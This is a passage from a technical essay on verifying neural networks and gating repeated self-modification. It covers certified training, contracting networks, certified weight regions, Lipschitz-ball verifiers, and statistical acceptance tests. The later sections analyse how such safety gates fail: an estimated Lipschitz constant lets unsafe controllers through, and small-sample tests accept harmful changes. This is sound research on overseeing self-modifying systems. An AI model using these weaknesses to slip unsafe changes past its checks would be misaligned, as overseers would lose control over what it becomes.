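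The scoring rewards soundness. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if it guesses right more than 15 times out of 16. But a false proof is penalized only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, so Marabou's false proofs about vision transformers in 2023 could go unnoticed.

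In 2026 the organisers also became stricter about counterexamples. They run the network on the proposed input in a fixed software environment, and the input refutes another tool's proof only if it violates the property with no tolerance. If the output misses a violation by no more than 10^−4, the tool that proposed the input still gets its points, but the tool that claimed the proof keeps its points too. Earlier competitions allowed a tolerance on the constraints themselves, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both count as correct.

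The ranking doesn't give an acceptance rate, because the tool with the most points on a benchmark scores 100 whether it solved every instance or one in ten. The other tools' scores are proportional to their points. Results also depend on the time limits, which can total at most six hours per benchmark. That allows six instances of one hour each, or a hundred of 3.6 minutes.

### Training with the bound in the loss

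Most networks are trained without regard to verification, so they may be safe even when simple bounds can't prove it. Certified training puts the verifier's bound into the loss function. Bound propagation is mostly matrix multiplication, so its result can be differentiated with respect to the network's weights. Li and colleagues divide the state space into boxes, compute a lower bound on the safety condition for each, and penalise the network by the amount the bound falls below zero. Where training can't raise the bound above zero, they split the box and continue.

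The more common approach, which Hyperlyve also uses, is to retrain on counterexamples. This can produce a network that satisfies the property but still has loose bounds. On a two-dimensional quadrotor model, certified training gave a network that took a fifth of the time to verify. Certified training brings more of the trained networks into the set of systems that the verifier accepts, without enlarging that set.

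*Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2026) uses the same idea to train controllers that keep a system inside a given polytope. It is enough to show that the velocity doesn't point outwards anywhere on the polytope's faces. A box often can't work. For example, a mass with position x₁ and velocity x₂ has dx₁/dt = x₂, and the controller sets dx₂/dt. If both x₁ and x₂ must stay between −1 and 1, the state (1, 1) leaves the box immediately, whatever the controller does, because the position is at its limit and still increasing.

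A third constraint, that x₁ + x₂ also stay between −1 and 1, cuts off this corner. With the controller u = −2x₁ − 3x₂, the resulting hexagon is invariant. On the face x₁ = 1, for example, x₂ can't be positive, so the position can't increase. On the face x₁ + x₂ = −1, the sum increases at a rate of exactly 2, while Harapanahalli and Coogan's interval bounds guarantee a rate of at least 4/3. This bound is loose but sufficient, because invariance only requires that the rate on this face not be negative.

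Each polytope has only two faces per constraint, so the check avoids the exponential number of corners. For a line of 28 vehicles with 56 state variables, the method used 84 constraints. Compiling the program took 478 seconds and training took 1,040 seconds. With four vehicles and eight state variables, training took 6.9 seconds. Each training step took about 86 times as long with seven times as many state variables, so time grew only slightly faster than quadratically over this range. All the vehicles run the same small controller, with three layers of 32 units, so these results are evidence of how the method scales with the number of state variables, not with the size of the network.

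On a model of a segway with three state variables, Harapanahalli and Coogan's simpler check took 150 seconds, while FI-ODE, an earlier method that samples the boundary of the region, took 2,758 seconds. But the simpler check certified a region with about 1% of the volume (0.00152, compared with 0.158 for FI-ODE), or roughly a fifth of the width in each direction. Harapanahalli and Coogan suspect that FI-ODE certifies a larger region because it can shape the region during training, whereas they fix the polytope beforehand.

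The segway test also still has one exponential factor, because the method halves the range of each of the model's eleven uncertain parameters, which gives 2,048 combinations. In the vehicle test, the loss contained only the safety condition, so the test doesn't show how well a controller would drive if it also had to pass the check.

### Networks that contract for every weight setting

A designer can avoid verifying a network after training by computing its weights from a formula that guarantees contraction. Gokhale and colleagues' formula for W, introduced with navigability, uses three matrices, P, Q and S₀. An ordinary optimiser can train them without constraints, because each can be built from unconstrained parameters. Any square matrix A gives a positive definite P = A'A + εI for a small ε > 0. Exponentials of arbitrary numbers give the positive diagonal entries of Q. Dividing any matrix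 by its largest singular value, if that value exceeds 1, gives an S₀ that stretches no vector. For any values training reaches, the network contracts at rate c in the metric P, with P and Q as the certificate.

The formula also removes the need to solve a large SDP. For 1,000 units, one matrix multiplication takes about 10^9 multiply-and-add steps, and forming W takes at most the equivalent of a few dozen of these multiplications. A single iteration of the interior-point solver for the same network took about 4 × 10^16 operations. Recurrent equilibrium networks apply the same principle to a larger class of models, in which units can also affect one another within a time step.

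The formula produces exactly the networks that the LMI accepts, so it excludes every contracting network that the LMI rejects. In the ring of three units, it excludes 18% of the networks that pass the vertex check. For a single unit, it excludes no contracting networks, since it produces every weight up to 1 − c.

Even if the formula were exact, requiring contraction would limit what a network can do. The unit dx/dt = −x + tanh(2x) has stable equilibria near 0.96 and −0.96, so it can store one bit indefinitely. A contracting network can't do this with constant input because it has only one equilibrium. It can retain information about its starting state for a while if c is small, but to keep 1% of an initial difference, measured in P, after 1,000 units of time, c can be at most about 0.0046. Losing this information is desirable in a controller that should recover from disturbances, but it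 is a serious drawback in a network that has to store information.

### How far this is from large language models

The Darboux barrier function, the largest in the table above, has about 66,000 parameters. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion, more than 2 million times as many as the barrier function and about 1,300 times as many as VGG-16. The number of inputs is an even bigger obstacle for methods that split the input. The vehicle example had 56 state variables, while a prompt of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) enters GPT-3's layers as about 12 million numbers.

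α,β-CROWN's library can already propagate bounds through transformers, so the architecture isn't the obstacle. But bounds loosen as they pass through more layers, and the verifier then needs more splits to tighten them again.

A faster verifier wouldn't help without a formal property to prove. α,β-CROWN needs a formula, such as F(x) > 0, and a stated set of inputs over which to prove it. One can write a formula for the claim that a language model's next word stays the same when the numbers representing the prompt change slightly, but nobody has one for the claim that its answers are honest or harmless. A second network could score the answers, and a verifier could in principle prove that the score stays above a limit, but the proof would apply only to the score, and the second network could mistakenly give a dishonest or harmful answer a high one.

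Contraction has a formula, but it would be the wrong requirement for a model that writes text by feeding its own output back in. The prompt is the starting state of that loop, so if the loop contracted, its behaviour would eventually be the same for every prompt.

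## What rejection costs when a network is changed again and again

An engineer who verifies one finished network can respond to a false rejection by adjusting the network or trying a slower verifier. False rejections matter more in training, automated search and self-modification, where a verifier may have to accept thousands of changes in a row. Each rejection also limits which networks the process can reach next.

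False rejections usually cluster, because similar networks have similar margins and relaxation gaps. If the rejected networks lie between the current network and a better one, proposing more small changes doesn't help. Random rejections would do little harm, since with an acceptance rate of 0.9, fifty accepted changes would take about 56 proposals.

### Two accepted islands

The ring of three units used to show the LMI's losses also shows how this can happen. Let its two weights, a and b, vary separately, so that W has rows (0, a, b), (b, 0, a) and (a, b, 0). Suppose the network does its task only if a ≥ b and a² + b² ≥ 1.8, where the second condition rules out weak connections.

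The contracting networks that meet this requirement form a connected set. When all three units are on, a difference with equal components changes at rate −1 + a + b, so contraction requires a + b < 1. On the circle a² + b² = 1.8 this condition is also sufficient, because the vertex check with P = I accepts every point that satisfies it. If a contracting network lies outside the circle, its weights can be shrunk until it reaches the circle, and it remains contracting throughout. Any network in the set can therefore be changed into any other by shrinking its weights to reach the circle, moving along the circle and increasing the weights again.

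The LMI accepts only part of this set. W rotates every vector whose components sum to zero and scales it by a factor of √(a² − ab + b²). By the same symmetry argument as before, the LMI has a solution exactly when a + b < 1 and this factor is below 2 + (a + b)/2.

| a | b | Stretch factor | Limit | Vertex check with P = I | LMI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.9 | 1.65 | 2.05 | accepts | accepts |
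| 0 | −1.35 | 1.35 | 1.325 | accepts | rejects |
| −0.9 | −1 | 0.95 | 1.05 | accepts | accepts |

The first and last networks lie in separate regions that the LMI accepts. Between these regions is a wedge of safe networks that the LMI rejects, and the gap is about 0.42 at its narrowest. A process that changes (a, b) by less than that in each step can't cross the gap, although a safe path exists.

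A high acceptance rate doesn't guarantee that the accepted set is connected. The LMI accepts 85% of the safe networks on the circle, but they form two separate pieces. As the value of a² + b² required by the task falls toward 16/9, the rate approaches 100% and the gap narrows, but the set remains in two pieces. A set can also be connected when the rate is low: the single-unit verifier that accepts only −1 < w < 1 rejects most of the safe weights in a wide range, but the weights it accepts form one interval.

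Without the lower limit on a² + b², the process could cross by passing through weaker weights. It might also get around the wedge if it could change all nine entries of W separately. The formula that guarantees contraction doesn't close the gap, because it produces only networks that the LMI accepts.

### Certifying a region of weights in advance

A process that makes many changes can avoid checking each one by first certifying a whole region of parameter settings. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) call such a region a locally invariant domain. It is connected, it contains the current setting, and every setting in it keeps an average score within a limit. In their experiments, the score is the error rate on an earlier task. If an update lands outside the domain, the method moves it to the nearest point inside, so the guarantee holds whatever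 data or training algorithm produced the update. Because the domain is connected, it can't include two areas of acceptable settings unless the method can also certify a path between them.

Finding the largest domain is intractable, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues restrict the search to simple shapes. In a box, each weight has its own lower and upper limit. Zonotopes, the shapes that a linear map can make from a cube, are more flexible. Suppose safety requires |w₁ − w₂| ≤ 0.1. The safe weights then form an infinite diagonal strip. The largest square box inside it has sides of 0.1, while a zonotope can extend along the strip to any finite length.

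The method bounds the worst score in a box of weights by propagating intervals for the weights, instead of the inputs, through the network. This takes at most four times the computation of an ordinary forward pass. Gradient steps then enlarge the box, while a multiplier increases the penalty whenever the bound exceeds the limit. Accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the search uses a smooth substitute, but the final certificate uses accuracy itself.

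The average is over a distribution of inputs, but the verifier has only N examples from it. By Hoeffding's inequality, the measured error rate must be below the limit by at least √(ln(1/β)/(2N)) for the certificate to hold with probability 1 − β. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, this margin is 3.9 percentage points. The calculation is valid only if those examples were not used to choose the box.

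Interval bounds loosen with depth, and uncertainty in the early layers contributes most to this. The search therefore tends to give these layers very narrow intervals, which can effectively freeze them in a deep network. A larger box isn't necessarily more useful. In one test, the box was still growing after 1,000 iterations, but the boxes that left the most room for learning the next task appeared early in the search. Later iterations mostly widened the intervals of weights that hardly affected the output. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save several boxes during the search and choose among them when the next task arrives.

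Each new task adds a box, and the weights must stay in the intersection of all the boxes. The intersection always contains the current weights, so a safe setting always exists, but the room for changing the weights can only shrink. Keeping some data from earlier tasks avoids this, because the method can then compute one new box for all the tasks together.

The handwritten-digit experiments split the ten digits into five tasks of two digits each and trained a small convolutional network on them in sequence. Every method designed to prevent forgetting retained the earlier tasks when the network was told which task an image came from, but average accuracy fell as tasks accumulated when it wasn't told. In the latter case, the certified method remained competitive with uncertified ones and also gave a lower limit on accuracy. With 15,000 stored examples, it beat A-GEM, an uncertified method that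 also stores data, when the network had to distinguish all the digits seen so far. For colour photographs, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used a pretrained 18-layer network but changed only its last layer after the first task, which avoids the problem with early layers.

### A ball that moves

Scrivens uses a ball as the certified region. Its centre is a parameter setting θ₀ that has passed a full check with safety margin m. Its radius is r = m/L, where L is a Lipschitz constant that limits how much the behaviour changes per unit change in the parameters. The verifier accepts θ if ‖θ − θ₀‖ < r, because the behaviour then differs from that at θ₀ by less than the margin.

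For contraction, one can calculate such a ball without estimates. With P = I, the smallest eigenvalue of M(D) over all vertices is about 0.027 for the two-unit matrix W_a. Adding a matrix E to the weights changes M(D) by at most twice the largest singular value of E, so every network within about 0.013 of W_a also contracts. The metric that proves the best rate for W_a gives a radius of about 0.045, so a better metric also allows larger steps.

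To go further, the process must verify a new point inside the ball and make it the new centre. Travelling one unit of distance takes at least L/m full checks, so a thin margin slows progress but does not stop it. In the ring of three units, the process can cross the rejected wedge with about ten balls if the vertex check verifies each centre, but it cannot cross if the LMI is used instead.

Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, tested moving balls on small controllers. On a simulated arm without obstacles, the radius grew from 0.074 to 0.78 over ten balls as the arm's performance improved. With obstacles in the workspace, it shrank from 0.084 to 0.005 in a representative run, as the search pushed the arm towards the safety limit. In one of five such runs, the verifier accepted six unsafe controllers in 400 checks. A valid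 L would have prevented this, but Scrivens estimated L as 2.5 times the largest change per unit observed in a sample.

For controllers with up to 17,408 parameters, Scrivens also derives provable values of L and describes the absence of false acceptances there as unconditional. But the proposed changes were scaled to the estimated radius, which for the largest controller was 0.0238, while the provable radius was 0.00003. Changes scaled to the estimated radius are typically hundreds of times too long for the provable one, so a verifier using the provable radius would reject practically all of them.

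### The tests on language models

For GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, Scrivens reports an acceptance rate of 0.352 and no false acceptances. The changes affected only 147,456 parameters in adapters, which are small matrices trained while the original weights stay fixed. "Safe" meant that perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value of 16.3. This criterion doesn't measure whether the model's answers are harmful.

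The rate depends mostly on how many samples Scrivens took inside and outside the ball. All 50 sampled changes inside were safe, and so were 92 of the 100 outside, which gives 50/(50 + 92) = 0.352. If Scrivens had taken only 50 samples outside, with the same share safe, the rate would have been 0.52. The 50 safe samples inside are also weak evidence that every change inside is safe, since up to about 6% could still be unsafe at 95% confidence.

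The radius didn't come from the safety argument either, but from a cap that Scrivens set at half the length of the adapters' parameter vector, which gave 2.53. With a margin m of 16.31 and an estimated L of 0.168, the safety argument gives a radius m/L of about 97. Scrivens estimated L from sampled directions and applied a safety factor of five. Scrivens also gives a formula for a provable L in transformers, but as stated it leaves out how later layers amplify a change, although its derivation includes this.

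A larger test adapted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion parameters, over 200 training steps. Scrivens reports that the ball accepted 79% of the steps without a new full check, which consisted of ten adversarial prompts. When the full check used 50 prompts, it rejected 20 of the 49 models it examined, and the final model counted as unsafe. The number of prompts passed changes in jumps as the weights vary, so it has no Lipschitz constant.

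Even a provable ball covers only the scenarios in the full check. The robot controllers had to avoid obstacles on a finite list of routes, for example 100 pairs of start and target points. A controller can pass the check on all of them and still hit an obstacle on another route. To cover every route in a region, the full check would have to use bounds over sets of starting points, as α,β-CROWN does.

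### The claim about classifiers

Scrivens argues that no classifier can replace the ball verifier. A classifier here computes some features of a proposed change and uses them to accept or reject it. Let δ be the share of unsafe changes it accepts and TPR the share of safe ones. The main assumption is that any set of feature values that sometimes occurs for safe changes also sometimes occurs for unsafe ones. It follows that a classifier with δ = 0 accepts no safe changes either. More generally, if the two distributions aren't too different, TPR ≤ Cδ^β for some constants C and β < 1.

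If δ falls at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p > 1, the total risk stays finite. The bound then implies that a classifier's acceptance rates for safe changes also have a finite sum, so the process eventually almost stops. For example, suppose the features of safe and unsafe changes follow normal distributions one standard deviation apart, and the values of δ may add up to at most 1 over a million steps. The classifier's acceptance rates then add up to at most 87, compared with 500,000 for a verifier that accepts half of all safe changes. Scrivens notes that if risk falls more slowly, for example as 1/(n ln² n), a classifier may keep the total risk finite and still accept changes indefinitely.

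The theorem doesn't separate classifiers from verifiers as cleanly as Scrivens suggests. The ball verifier is a classifier with one feature, the distance from θ₀. The bound doesn't apply to it because no unsafe change has a distance below r, so the overlap assumption fails. If the weights determine whether a network is safe, the assumption also fails for any classifier whose features include all the weights, because no weight vector is both safe and unsafe. Several classifiers in Scrivens's experiments received all 240 weights and still made mistakes. The theorem doesn't explain those mistakes, which show how hard it is to learn the boundary from 1,000 examples.

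The comparison also used different step sizes for the classifiers and the ball verifier. The classifiers were tested on random changes with a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight, about 19% of which were safe. The ball verifier was tested on 500 changes about 30 times smaller. All 500 were safe and it accepted them all, but so would a gate that accepted everything. At the classifiers' step size, the ball verifier accepts fewer than one change in a million.

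### Searching with and without certificates

Using the verifier during the search made a large difference in the docking experiment in *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado et al., 2026). The controllers steer a spacecraft to a target under a speed limit that tightens as the spacecraft approaches. Each candidate pairs a linear controller, which calculates thrust from four state variables, with a matrix P that defines a quadratic Lyapunov function. The verifier uses exact arithmetic to check whether P proves that the system is stable and obeys the speed limit.

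The search made random changes to the best candidates so far and ranked the results by their cost in simulation. In 20 runs without verification, none of the 10,120 new designs passed the check. The starting populations had contained certified designs, but the search discarded them all after the first generation. Jain and colleagues then repeated the search with the same cost and kind of random changes, but reserved half the places among the retained candidates for certified designs. This time 515 of 10,120 new designs passed.

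To test whether the unverified search had kept good controllers and only let their P matrices drift, Jain and colleagues looked for new certificates for the 9,399 controllers that passed a numerical stability test. Lyapunov equations with eight different weightings certified none of them, and SDPs at twenty contraction rates certified two. The same procedures did certify controllers from the starting populations. The search had therefore mostly moved to controllers for which these methods don't find a certificate.

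This doesn't show that those controllers are dangerous. Jain and colleagues describe a standard controller design that never broke the speed limit in simulation, yet their method found no certificate for it. Other certificates might exist. The controllers are also linear, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about neural networks, where certificates are harder to find and check.

Step size also mattered for CMA-ES, a standard optimiser that adapts its step size. Its first steps were so wide that almost every candidate was uncertified, so it had nothing to compare. It typically stopped after 56 of its 534 permitted proposals. With restarts and initial steps a hundred times smaller, it used all its proposals, and its median guaranteed docking time fell from 182 steps to 121.

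A process that can make large, well-chosen changes depends less on the accepted set being connected. When GPT-6 Astra, a language model, proposed some of the candidates, its first batch already gave a median guarantee of 40 steps, and the final median was 38.5. A classical optimiser that chose certificates for the same objective also reached 40. These results don't show whether the certified designs form one connected set, but both methods found good designs without many small steps.

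### Allowing a small risk of error

A gate can also accept changes on statistical evidence while limiting the total risk of error. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a proposed change improves an average score. Test k accepts a change that brings no improvement with probability at most α_k. If the α_k add up to at most 5%, the chance of any wrong acceptance over the whole process is also at most 5%. One suitable choice is α_k = 0.05/(k(k + 1)).

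Later tests must meet stricter standards, but the amount of evidence they need grows slowly. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1 and the gate should accept an improvement of 0.02 with probability 90%. By Wu and colleagues' formula, about 59,000 comparisons are enough for the first test and 158,000 for the thousandth. The process can therefore continue indefinitely within its error budget as long as it keeps finding improvements of that size. This is consistent with Scrivens's theorem, which limits how well the features can distinguish safe from unsafe changes, because each test here uses more evidence than the last and so distinguishes them better.

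Such a gate has no relaxation gap, so it could accept networks that a relaxation rejects. But it needs more comparisons in total when the steps are small. Halving the improvement per step quadruples the number of comparisons in each test and doubles the number of steps, so the same total improvement takes about eight times as many comparisons. Small steps are better for a ball verifier, which accepts only changes that are small enough.

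Skipping the strict test is risky. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs in which a process adjusted a numerical integration method over 40 rounds. A gate that compared each change on only eight sampled tasks accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of the runs. Tolerating small losses is also risky because they can add up. If each accepted update may lower accuracy by half a percentage point, twenty may lower it by ten points. Wu and colleagues credit Feng and colleagues with studying this problem in medical prediction models in 2021.

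The guarantee also requires fresh random samples and an evaluation that the system can't alter, and it covers only the average score. If a network fails on one input in a million, a 95% chance of seeing a failure requires about three million random samples. Contraction is even harder to test this way, because random sampling can easily miss the only vertex that fails. A process that requires both contraction and better performance can use a verifier to check the first and a statistical test to check the second.
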